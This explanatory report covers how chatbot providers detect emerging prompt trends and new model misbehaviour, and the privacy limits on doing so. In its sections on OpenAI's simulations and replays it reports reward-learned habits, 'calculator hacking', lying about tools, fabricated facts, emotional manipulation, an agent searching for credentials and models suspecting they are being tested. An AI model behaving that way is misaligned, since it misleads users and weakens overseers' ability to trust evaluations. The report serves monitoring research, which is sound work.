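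In March 2026, after a bigger rise with GPT-5.4, OpenAI found that mentions of "goblin" were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions. A goblin joke going round the internet could also have caused a rise, because users would have brought it to ChatGPT and the model would have repeated it. But OpenAI reasoned that a broad internet trend would have spread more evenly.

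The other 97.5 percent of responses contained the remaining 33.3 percent of mentions, so the ratio of the two rates is

(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. If they had mentioned goblins only as often as the rest, the total number of mentions would have been about a third of what it was.

This is strong evidence against a fashion that affected everyone, but it doesn't rule out users as the cause. People who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk more about fantasy games. More people may also have chosen the Nerdy personality over time. With a ratio of 78, if its share of responses grew from 1 to 2.5 percent, total mentions would rise by about 65 percent without any change in the model.

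OpenAI's analysis of the training process is more convincing. Reinforcement learning scores a model's outputs and makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. OpenAI compared outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2 percent of the datasets, the score meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to be higher for the outputs with creatures. Because the tasks were the same, a difference in what people asked can't explain this.

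OpenAI had applied that score only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in outputs with and without those instructions. OpenAI thinks the habit spread partly because the company reused some of the model's outputs as training examples. It found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the training examples for GPT-5.5, and identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as similar habits.

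OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, about four months after it first measured the rise. It also removed the score that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. It never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them to its coding agent, Codex.

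The rise in November showed only that something had changed. To find out what, OpenAI had to break the numbers down by personality and compare outputs for the same tasks, and it didn't do that until the goblin habit had become hard to miss. OpenAI might have moved faster if the habit had been dangerous rather than mostly harmless.

### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI's deployment simulation, published in June 2026, holds the requests fixed more directly. Williams and colleagues took a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next answer. Since the new model got real requests in their usual proportions, the researchers didn't need to sort them into groups. They used AI models to search the new answers for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and graders to measure the rates of 20 known kinds. After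 the release, they ran the same graders on live traffic to check the rates they had forecast.

Calculator hacking, in which the model passes off sums as web searches, was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour the researchers knew of in this traffic. They later had GPT-5.1, the first model to show it, answer conversations from before its release, and found that their search would have detected the behaviour. The requests predated the problem, so the new model must have caused it. This is a good sign, but it is only one case, and the behaviour is fairly common.

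The forecasts usually predicted the direction of large changes correctly. Over three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content, such as hate or sexual content, changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation got the direction right for 12 of them (92 percent). It was wrong about sexual content from GPT-5.2, predicting a fall when the live rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 answers. When Williams and colleagues included deceptive and other misaligned behaviour, the simulation got the direction right 84 percent of the time.

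OpenAI's usual test set, made of conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved, got only 7 of the 13 right. Three of the six misses were for extremism, where no model failed on the set and so it predicted no change. A set of the hardest conversations can show whether a model has a weakness, but its mix of requests is very different from that of real traffic.

Forecasting the exact rates was harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5x across the releases, but some errors for GPT-5.4 were much larger.

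| Cases per 100,000 answers | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was very accurate and would have warned OpenAI that the rate was about to triple. The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21 and was wrong about the direction of the change. Emotional reliance is the category closest to the fake goodbye, because it covers answers that encourage harmful dependency or manipulate the user. Its rate rose to about two and a half times its previous level, although the forecast was for a slight fall.

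Williams and colleagues had also predicted that their forecasts for GPT-5.4 would beat a much simpler forecast that every rate would stay the same as with GPT-5.2, but they found no support for this. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The score depends on how surprising the live counts would be if the forecast were right, and the simulation's poor forecasts for fabricated facts and calculator hacking outweighed its good forecast for lying about tools.

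The simulation came closer than the no-change forecast for 8 of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. An early warning system needs to predict large changes well, but the provider doesn't know beforehand which rates will change. The simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's live rate by a factor of at least 1.5 for eight kinds of misbehaviour, and only five of those eight rates moved in the predicted direction.

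Some of these false signals come from comparing a simulated rate with a live one. For example, the simulated rate of harassment was 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, which predicted almost no change. Comparing GPT-5.4's simulated rate with GPT-5.2's live rate of 56.0 would have wrongly suggested a large drop. The live rate then rose slightly, to 63.4. The simulated rates were too low for both models, and comparing them with each other mostly cancels out the error.

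OpenAI now compares models by simulating them on the same kind of traffic. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 this way. It forecast a 40 percent rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05 to 0.07 percent of answers, and a fall of about 40 percent in bad answers on mental health. No other change was statistically significant. The test was loose, though, because about one in ten unchanged categories could pass it by chance. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the median error was a factor of only 1.2. But OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5.

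### Changed prompts and imperfect replay

A forecast can be wrong because people ask the new model for different things, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the live service. Williams and colleagues separated these errors by also having GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own release period. That gives two ratios:

- **Changed prompts:** the simulated rate on GPT-5.2's conversations ÷ the simulated rate on GPT-5.4's conversations
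- **Imperfect replay:** the simulated rate on GPT-5.4's conversations ÷ GPT-5.4's live rate

Multiplying the error from changed prompts by the error from imperfect replay gives the full error, which is the forecast divided by the live rate. The two errors can partly cancel. If changed prompts double the forecast and imperfect replay divides it by four, the forecast is half the live rate.

The largest errors came mainly from imperfect replay. With a perfect replay, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating answers with different software from the live service, which they have since corrected. Tools are a more lasting problem, because a web search may return different results today than it did last month.

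Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, changes in what people asked shifted the measured rates by a factor of about 2.5 at most, which is less than the factor of 3.7 by which the spread of one template raised the overall rate in the example at the start of this section. This is mildly reassuring, but the study covers a few months of ordinary traffic, and a template could double the number of bad answers in a narrow category without showing up in any of the 20 rates.

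Williams and colleagues also found that weekly rates typically varied more within one model's deployment than they changed from one model to the next. The change between models was larger only for the categories with the most variation. A provider that compares the week before a release with the week after could therefore mistake an ordinary fluctuation for an effect of the new model.

Changes between releases can also come from the provider. During those weeks, OpenAI updated the system prompt and made other adjustments, either of which could change the answers. A provider should keep a dated record of such changes and check it before attributing a change in the answers to a trend among users. The researchers concluded that they should probably have replayed only the most recent conversations, since older ones may no longer resemble what people ask.

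### Replaying the work of agents

Coding agents are harder to replay because they edit files and run commands, and an unreleased model could do real damage on a live system, so OpenAI has another model imitate the tools' responses. It tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks by its own employees. When the imitating model had no extra information, a second model asked to pick the real record out of a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6 percent of the time. When the imitating model could consult the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only versions of network services, the figure rose to 49.5 percent, about the same as guessing.

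OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that replay avoids the shifts in requests that affect monitoring of real use, though it warns of significant biases in some of its estimates for ChatGPT. For coding, OpenAI sorted the flagged cases by both the user's situation and what the model did wrong. For instance, GPT-5.5 was more likely than GPT-5.4 to act when the user had only asked a question. A provider could sort failures by template in the same way to see whether a new model had become worse in general or only on certain requests.

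OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on the same 54,218 coding tasks. Graders flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra. Because the tasks were the same, a change in users cannot explain this 53 percent fall. However, Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol. OpenAI also found more reasoning about grading and monitoring than in its earlier simulation for GPT-5.6, and attributed the increase to a shift in the conversations.

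However, a replay can change how a model behaves. Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6 percent of these tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol and 0.76 percent in the original traffic. If that suspicion made Astra behave better, the comparison would make it look better than it is in real use. OpenAI repeated the comparison using only tasks in which neither model voiced such a suspicion, and Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags. Suspicion of a test is therefore less likely to explain the difference, though a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

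### The WildChat test

Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, a set of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to let researchers publish them. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each answer 100,000 of the conversations and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in live ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. They were right about which of two models would do better 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

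These results are surprisingly good for conversations that are two to three years out of date. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) also reports that GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat at about the same rate as in real use. Users wrote those messages in 2023, before GPT-5.1 existed, so the behaviour didn't depend on a recent trend in users' prompts.

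WildChat did much worse on six kinds of misbehaviour closely linked to agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors were about 37 times as large for these as for the others. About two thirds of the conversations they used had at most two user messages, and 3 percent contained only a greeting. Old public chats can therefore help outsiders check for common faults in conversation, but they provide little evidence of how a model behaves during a long task with tools.

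### Testing a template that didn't exist before

A simulation based on old conversations can't test a prompt template that users adopt later. A simulation run in the summer of 2026 could have measured how a new model answered ordinary goodbyes, but not how it answered the fake goodbye that spread in the autumn. OpenAI acknowledges that old traffic may not match how people use a model after a world event or a major product change.

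Even a template already in the old conversations may be too rare to notice. In the earlier sampling example, the template produced one bad reply in 500,000 conversations. OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

Once a template has appeared, though, the provider can collect copies from real conversations and run them through both the current model and the previous one as often as it likes. If both fail equally often, the template has exposed an old weakness, and going back to the previous model won't help. If only the current model fails, the fault is new and may also affect unrelated requests, so blocking the template would hide the fault without fixing it.

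When failures are rare, the provider needs many replays to tell whether two models differ. Suppose the old model fails on 0.2% of replays and the new one on 0.1%. With 1,000 answers from each model, the provider would expect two failures from the old model and one from the new, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. With 20,000 answers from each, it would expect about 40 and 20, and the difference of 20 would have a margin of error of about 15.

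Before launching a new model, the provider can run the same test on it using every template that has caused trouble so far. It should report these results separately from the forecast for ordinary traffic because these templates, like OpenAI's set of difficult conversations, are not representative of that traffic. To estimate the effect of one template spreading again, the provider can put that template's failure rate into the formula for the overall rate. If the template's failure rate were 200 per 100,000 and the rate for everything else were 1 per 100,000, the overall rate would reach 10 per 100,000 when the template made up about 4.5 percent of traffic. If the new model halved the template's failure rate, the template would have to make up about 9 percent of traffic to produce the same overall rate.

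## Counting trends while protecting users' privacy

A provider has to process what people have told its chatbot to count a prompt template, grade its answers and replay it on a new model. What people have told it may include an illness, a bankruptcy or a plan to leave a partner. The provider can limit what its staff and the public learn about any one person by removing identifying details, hiding small groups, or adding noise (small random errors) to its counts. The provider can add the noise to its totals (central differential privacy), or each user's device can add noise before it reports anything (local differential privacy). Most of these protections delay a warning, because they hide small numbers and every trend starts with a few people.

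### Removing identifiers

A program can delete names, addresses and phone numbers, and replace each account name with a random code so that it can still count accounts. These steps barely delay a warning. Clio does something similar when it summarises conversations.

The protection is weak, though, because a few ordinary facts can be enough to identify someone. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) ran their own copy of Clio on 100 invented medical conversations. When Claude Haiku 3 wrote the summaries, 22 percent of them still included the person's age, 53 percent the gender and 49 percent the disease. A useful summary of a medical conversation may have to mention the disease, but adding age and gender makes the person easier to identify. Haiku 3 dates from 2024, so a newer model might leave out more of these details.

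### Minimum group sizes

A provider can also hide any group with fewer than a set number of accounts. If use of a template grows at a steady rate, the delay is

doubling time × log₂(minimum size ÷ current number of accounts)

Suppose 10 accounts use a template and the number doubles every 12 hours. With a minimum of 1,000 accounts, the template stays hidden for 12 × log₂(100) ≈ 80 hours. A minimum of 50 would hide it for 28 hours. If the number doubled once a week instead, the minimum of 1,000 would hide the template for more than six weeks.

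Sampling lengthens the delay. If the provider analyses one conversation in 500, as in the earlier sampling example, a minimum of 50 hides the template until about 25,000 people have used it. At the same growth rate, reaching that number takes 5.6 days.

After the privacy test that linked a cluster to an open-source project, Anthropic said it would substantially raise the minimum cluster sizes in its future studies, which would lengthen this delay. A longer delay does little harm to a study that comes out months later, but the same minimums would be a poor choice for an alarm.

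Even a large minimum group size doesn't guarantee privacy. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70 percent show low frustration and 29 percent medium. Anyone can work out that the remaining conversation showed high frustration, even though the system hid that figure. Similarly, if a provider reports 1,204 users of a template one day and 1,203 after someone closes their account, a reader who knows about the closure can guess that the person used the template.

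### Central differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn by comparing results in this way. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition. Take two sets of records, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them contains an extra record. A program M meets the definition if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

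The parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure, often one in a million. If both are 0, the results are equally likely with or without the record, so they reveal nothing. With ε = 1, one record can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely. With ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000, which is a very weak limit.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a neighbour sent a certain template. A count published with ε = 1 and δ = 0 can raise that estimate to at most 23 percent, even if that person knows what everyone else sent.

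If each person appears once in a count, the provider can add a random number to it before publishing, drawn from the Laplace distribution with density (ε ÷ 2)e^(−ε|x|). This noise has a standard deviation of √2 ÷ ε, so with ε = 1 the published count is typically off by one or two people, however many users the service has. The noise would barely affect the detection methods. In the earlier example of a template with 41 users a day, it would raise the standard deviation from about 6.4, due to chance alone, to about 6.6.

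New templates need an extra precaution. If the provider published a row for every prompt it found, the presence of a unique prompt would be enough to expose its author. The provider can instead add noise to each count and publish only the rows whose noisy counts exceed a threshold. *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule of this kind to select keywords. If each person contributes one item, the threshold is about 1 + ln(1 ÷ δ) ÷ ε. With ε = 1 and δ at one in a million, the threshold is about 15 people. A template that grew from 10 users at the rate above would pass it in about seven hours.

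The provider must add much more noise to each count if it publishes counts repeatedly and wants to keep the same privacy guarantee. Under the simplest accounting rule, the ε values of all the results that include a person's data add up. An hourly count over a 30-day month gives 720 results. To keep each person's total ε at 1, the provider would have to use an ε of 1/720 for each count, and the noise would have a standard deviation of about 1,000 people.

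A provider can avoid this by protecting each conversation instead of each person. A conversation with one prompt falls into a single hour, so every hourly count can use the full ε of 1. But then someone with 30 conversations has a combined ε of up to 30, which gives them almost no protection. Many published systems make this choice, so a stated ε may cover only a single conversation.

Central noise also leaves the original conversations with the provider. The noise protects users from people who see only the published counts, but not from an employee who can access the conversations or a thief who copies them.

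### Local differential privacy

With local noise, the provider need not receive anyone's true answer. In the simplest version, randomised response, each device has probability p of reporting truthfully whether its user sent the template, and otherwise reports the opposite. For a given ε, p is e^ε ÷ (1 + e^ε), or about 0.73 when ε is 1. A person who never sent the template then has a 27 percent chance of being reported as having sent it.

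The provider can correct for these false answers in the total. If Y of N devices report yes, its estimate of the number of users is

(Y − N(1 − p)) ÷ (2p − 1)

If nobody had sent the template, about 268,900 of one million devices would still report yes. If 2,000 people had sent it, the expected number would rise by only 924, while chance makes the actual number vary by about 443 either way. Dividing 443 by 2p − 1, which is 0.46, gives an error of about 960 people in the estimate. A template used by fewer than about 2,900 people, three times the error, would be hard to detect.

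The error grows with the square root of the number of devices. With 100 million devices, the error is about 9,600 people, so the template would need about 28,800 users. The next table shows the delays for a template that starts with 10 users and doubles every 12 hours, if the provider counts everyone and adds noise only once.

| Protection | Users before the trend is visible | Delay |
|---|---|---|
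| Central noise, ε = 1 | about 15 | 7 hours |
| Minimum group of 50 | 50 | 1.2 days |
| Minimum group of 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.3 days |
| Local noise, ε = 1, one million devices | about 2,900 | 4.1 days |
| Local noise, ε = 1, 100 million devices | about 28,800 | 5.7 days |

*Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* (2025) describes how Apple uses local noise to find popular prompts for Genmoji, which are emoji generated from short descriptions such as "dinosaur in a cowboy hat". Apple polls randomly chosen devices, whose users have opted in to analytics, to find out whether a particular fragment of a prompt has appeared on them. A device may give the true answer, report another fragment at random or report no match. Apple sets the rate of random answers so that hundreds of people must use a term before Apple can detect it. The reports contain no IP address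 or account identifier.

Hundreds of people is well below the 2,900 in the example, but a weaker privacy guarantee could explain the difference. With a million devices and ε = 4, the limit would be about 410 people.

Apple says the method isn't effective for features that handle longer sentences or whole emails. This is probably because the server has to check for specific fragments, and few people write the same long text, so there are too many possible fragments to check. For emails, Apple instead has a model write artificial messages on many subjects and sends their embeddings to devices. Each device finds the embedding closest to a few of its user's recent emails and reports the result with noise added. A chatbot provider could track a long template in the same way, but only after it had found the template or guessed something close to it.

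Local noise can make it slow to discover trends, as Google found with its Android keyboard, Gboard, which has to learn new words without collecting private ones. *Private federated discovery of out-of-vocabulary words for Gboard* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which phones add noise to the words they report. If the server combines the reports anonymously, the released list has a central ε of 0.315. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) reports that Google's local method gave only a weak guarantee, an ε of 10 per device per day, if the server looked at individual reports. The method also took weeks to run and often found no new words in languages with few users. A prompt template spreading in one of those languages might stop spreading before such a system detected it.

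### Secure hardware

Google's replacement for that method found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days, with an ε of ln 3 per device per week. That is a factor of 3, compared with 22,000 for an ε of 10. The phones encrypt their words and upload them with a list of the programs that may process them. A separate service releases the decryption keys only if those exact programs are running in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that even the server's administrators cannot inspect. The programs add central noise to the totals and release only the noisy result.

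*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin et al., 2025) describes a system that extends this to unstructured text by running a language model inside the protected hardware to classify each upload. Outsiders can check which programs have access, because Google publishes the code and records each version in a public log. The system doesn't yet prevent leaks through side channels, such as the timing of programs or the length of encrypted data, and it relies on the chip maker not colluding with Google.

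This is the most promising way to combine fast counts with strong privacy, but it would make trends harder to investigate once a prompt monitor had found them. The provider would know that 5,000 people had used a template but would be unable to open any of their conversations. It could run a grader inside the hardware and release a noisy failure rate, but its staff couldn't read a random sample of conversations to check the grader.

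An ordinary chatbot provider receives the text of every prompt to answer it, and usually stores it. Adding noise on the user's device, or running analytics in a sealed system, does little to protect privacy if staff can search the same conversation in another database.

### How Clio protects privacy

Clio's published design relies on several imperfect safeguards instead of differential privacy. Tamkin and colleagues say that formal guarantees are hard to apply because the system produces detailed written descriptions. They describe four layers:

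1. The model that summarises each conversation leaves out private information.
2. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts.
3. The model that describes each cluster gets a second instruction to leave out private information.
4. Another model reads the descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information.

Private information here includes anything that could identify a small group, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15. When the researchers audited the system on 5,000 conversations, they found no private information in the final clusters. This is encouraging, but there were far fewer clusters than conversations. If clusters averaged 100 conversations each, as in Clio's published cost estimate, the audit covered only about 50 clusters. Finding no leaks in 50 clusters is compatible with up to about 6 percent of clusters containing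 private information.

The audit also used ordinary conversations, but Annamalai and colleagues tested what an attacker could learn by planting conversations. They attacked a local copy of Clio containing 1,000 public chats and one invented medical chat, and tried to learn the invented patient's disease from the published descriptions. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom. With Claude models running the system, the attack identified the disease in 39 percent of cases, compared with 22 percent by guessing from those facts alone. A more cautious version guessed in only 17 percent of cases but was right every time. They also found that an AI auditor missed major leaks.

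Larger datasets were safer. With 100,000 chats, the cautious attack worked for only about 2 percent of the patients, even though the attacker now knew five symptoms. Claude's real traffic is much larger, so the rate would probably be lower. But a low rate doesn't lessen the harm to a person whose illness the system reveals.

Anthropic considers such an attack possible but too difficult to be worth the reward. It publishes the dates of a study only afterwards, so an attacker wouldn't know when to plant conversations, and random sampling would leave out most of the planted ones. In 2026 it gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to identify people in its research data, and they could not identify anyone. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit left out attackers who know a study's design, such as acquaintances of the outside researchers,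 and that a good audit should assume a stronger attacker than seems practical today.

Both arguments have some merit. Anthropic's safeguards probably stop most realistic attacks on published results. But unlike a differential privacy guarantee, their strength depends on how many conversations an attacker can plant and how well several models follow instructions.

### Urania and later systems

Liu and colleagues at Google built Urania to give Clio-style results with such a guarantee. It turns summaries of conversations into embeddings and uses a noisy form of k-means to find cluster centres. It then adds noise to the cluster sizes and drops the small clusters. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and a second model describes the cluster using only the most common keywords.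 Because that model never sees a conversation, nobody can trick it into repeating one.

The researchers ran Urania and a simplified, non-private version of Clio on a public collection of chats and measured how many of Clio's topics Urania also found.

| ε for clustering | ε for keywords | Share of topics found |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | No noise | 0.907 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.723 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.461 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.271 |
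| 2 | 1 | 0.078 |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to about 300 at the strictest, so the average cluster became about twelve times as large. Even the strictest setting was fairly loose, with a total ε of at least 4, including 1 for the noisy cluster sizes. AI judges preferred Urania's descriptions to the non-private ones in 62 to 70 percent of comparisons, but a description can read well even when most of the topics are missing.

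These losses would be serious for a prompt monitor because a new template starts as a small group, which the noisy clustering tends to lose. The fixed list of 200 general keywords is also a problem, since it may have no words for what is new about a template.

Later systems lose less information, at least on some tasks. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) turns conversations into a table of categories and releases an artificial table with similar statistics. On questions with definite answers about 10,000 synthetic chats, it scored 71.3 percent, compared with 3.3 percent for Urania. Chen, Ni and colleagues also had an AI agent write reports from each system's results and compared them with reference findings for the same chats. At ε = 1, reports based on Urania recovered only 17.7 percent of the findings, though 65.3 percent of their statements were correct.

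The comparison favours SHIP because SHIP gets the analysts' questions in advance and builds its table to answer them, whereas Urania is meant for open-ended exploration. A provider could use a system like SHIP to watch for a kind of request it already worries about, but the system would be less suited to spotting a prompt template nobody has thought of.

CALLIOPE has a model propose topics from a noisy list of common keywords and then assign conversations to them, without using embeddings. When ε is very small, Urania's clusters become almost random, while CALLIOPE produces fewer and broader topics. If no keyword passes the threshold, the model suggests topics from its general knowledge. These could look plausible but miss anything new. Cohen and colleagues ran CALLIOPE on fixed collections of text. An early warning system would have to tell noise from real new trends in a continuous stream,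 which they say remains an open challenge.

Urania and CALLIOPE protect each conversation or document separately. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) describes a system that can protect all of a user's data together, by first limiting how much each user contributes. This protection suits people who talk to a chatbot every day, though the limit discards some of their data.

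Google has also applied Urania to viral prompts. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) studied 2.1 million Gemini conversations from the first quarter of 2026. They kept 375 clusters of viral and social image requests, including one for pictures of people crying with celebrities in convenience stores at night. The total ε was at most 0.04, so adding or removing a conversation could change the probability of any result by at most about 4 percent. They also dropped clusters with fewer than 50 conversations, and nobody looked at an individual prompt or image.

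This shows that a provider can describe large trends under a very strict privacy guarantee. It is weaker evidence for early warning, because the researchers identified the viral clusters by matching them with trends they knew from the press and social media. They published the results in November and didn't assess whether any of the images were harmful.

Random sampling, which the study also used, strengthens a privacy guarantee because any one conversation was probably left out. But it slows detection, because with a 1 percent sample, it takes about 1,500 users to reach a threshold of 15 people in the sample. In the earlier example, the delay rises from seven hours to 3.6 days.

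### The dispute over safety access

Tamkin and colleagues say that Anthropic's safety investigations drop the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check so that the company can identify accounts that break its rules and act against them. A minimum size would also hide a network run from a handful of accounts, or a dangerous template in its first days. The authorised staff who trace results to accounts may also read conversations the system has flagged.

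The two uses partly overlap. Anthropic says that when research studies reveal violations, it passes the aggregated results to its Safeguards team. Its help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* describes research in which staff cannot access raw conversations and each finding represents "a meaningful diversity of users". A user who read only that description would not expect the safety investigations.

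The main argument for this access is that tests before release can't anticipate everything people will do. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had Claude select conversations about US politics, voting and democratic participation, then grouped them with Clio and had staff review the clusters. Many were harmless, such as explanations of the political system. Others led to closer review and sometimes to account removals, mostly for general campaign work that broke Anthropic's rules, such as writing campaign material.

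The same case shows why people might object. To find the rule-breakers, Anthropic had to search the political conversations of people who had broken no rule. A system that can detect scam templates can also identify everyone who sends a protest template. A provider could use it to list the users who had asked about joining QuitGPT, the campaign against ChatGPT subscriptions, and a government could demand the list.

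Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that such a system could threaten civil liberties and that users may find it invasive. They say Anthropic restricts who can see the results, limits how long it keeps data, works with summaries where possible and doesn't automatically ban accounts based on a cluster. They also argue that describing the system publicly encourages other companies to handle such tools responsibly. The precautions are sensible, but users have to trust Anthropic to follow them. The privacy standard that the Imperial College team tested covers research data shared with outsiders and explicitly excludes Anthropic's internal use of the system.

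Adding noise can't solve the separate problem of group privacy. Suppose a provider publishes an accurate count showing that speakers of one language are asking unusually often about deportation. The count identifies nobody, but the authorities could use it against the whole community. Differential privacy wouldn't prevent this, because it is designed to preserve facts about large groups. Clio doesn't support analysis by geography, which helps, but Tamkin and colleagues do compare conversations by language. Anthropic treats a finding about a small, recognisable group, such as one local congregation, as a privacy harm. For larger groups, it says the concern should be addressed when designing and approving each study.

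Users may also object to how their conversations are used. Someone who asks a chatbot about a lump expects medical information and may not expect the conversation to be used in a study or an investigation. Anthropic says its terms allow both uses. Asking users to opt in would answer the objection better. Anthropic limited one of its 2026 studies, on coding, to users who had agreed to let it use their data to improve its models. But a safety monitor that relied on opt-in could miss people who plan to misuse a model, since they can decline.

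Providers need to trace accounts much more when they investigate misuse by users than misbehaviour by the model. To stop a spam network, a provider must know which accounts belong to it. If the fake goodbye makes ChatGPT pressure people to stay, the fault is in the model, and OpenAI can fix it without knowing who sent the message. It needs the wording of the template, a sample of replies and a count of accounts identified by random codes. A provider could therefore search for faults in its model without access to names, and require separate approval before anyone links a template to accounts.

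### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about any identifiable person. Replacing account names with codes doesn't exempt a provider that can still match the codes to accounts. The provider needs a legal basis for analysing prompt trends, has to tell users about the analysis, and may use and keep only the data it needs. The most likely basis is a "legitimate interest" in safety, which applies only if the analysis is necessary and users' rights don't outweigh that interest. If the analysis is likely to put people's rights at high risk, the provider must assess those risks before it starts.

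The GDPR also limits the use of data for new purposes, but it generally accepts statistics as compatible with the original purpose if there are proper safeguards. Under its recitals, which guide how courts read the rules, statistical work must not support decisions about a particular person. Counting how many people use a template meets that condition, but banning the accounts that use it is a decision about particular people, so the provider has to justify it separately.

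Stricter rules protect data about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, all of which turn up in any large sample of chats. To process such data, the provider needs a specific exception as well as a legitimate interest. The exception could be the user's explicit consent or a law that allows the processing for a substantial public interest. This is probably the hardest requirement to meet for a monitor that processes every chat, and it would apply directly to a run that deliberately selects political conversations.

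The GDPR does not cover truly anonymous results, but it does cover producing them from personal data. Anthropic checks its research data against three tests from draft guidelines published in 2026 by the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators. The data must not contain a combination of details unique to one person, allow anyone to match it with other information about the same person, or support a specific, meaningful conclusion about an individual. A published count of the people who sent the fake goodbye could pass all three tests, but the list of accounts behind it could not. The provider would therefore have to restrict access to the list and delete it once it was no longer needed.

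## What usage reports and public posts reveal

People outside an AI company cannot count its prompts or read its stored chats, but they can read the usage reports that some providers publish and collect the screenshots and conversations that users post online. Usage reports draw on real traffic, but they come out weeks or months later and mostly sort conversations by subject. Posts appear within minutes, but they include only what users choose to share.

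### What the companies publish

OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) and Microsoft's Copilot study, *It's About Time* (2025), cover consumer accounts. Every few months, Anthropic publishes an Economic Index on the tasks that people bring to Claude. The January edition was *Economic primitives* (2026), and PPC Land, a trade news site, gives the dates for the March edition. Sharma and colleagues' *Who's in Charge?*, also from Anthropic, is the only one of these reports that looks mainly for harm.

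| Report | Conversations | When people had them | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How People Use ChatGPT* | about 1.1 million | May 2024 to June 2025 | September 2025 |
| *It's About Time* | 37.5 million | January to September 2025 | December 2025 |
| *Who's in Charge?* | 1.5 million | one week in December 2025 | January 2026 |
| Economic Index, March edition | 1 million | 5 to 12 February 2026 | 24 March 2026 |

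Even the quickest of these took more than five weeks, and many viral prompts will have spread and faded by then. A template that began to spread on 13 February would not have been in the March sample.

OpenAI had AI models sort ChatGPT messages by subject. Nearly 80 percent of use was for practical guidance, looking for information or writing. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9 percent of messages, and games and role-play 0.4 percent. In the summer of 2025, ChatGPT was getting about 18 billion messages a week. If 2 million people had sent the fake goodbye in one of those weeks, and the models had put every one of those messages under relationships, that subject's share would have risen from 1.90 to 1.91 percent.

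In the study, the share of messages about images and other media jumped in April 2025, just after OpenAI released a new image generator and users filled social media with pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. The study came out five months later, when the trend was already widely known. A trend probably has to make up at least a percent or so of all traffic to show up in categories this broad.

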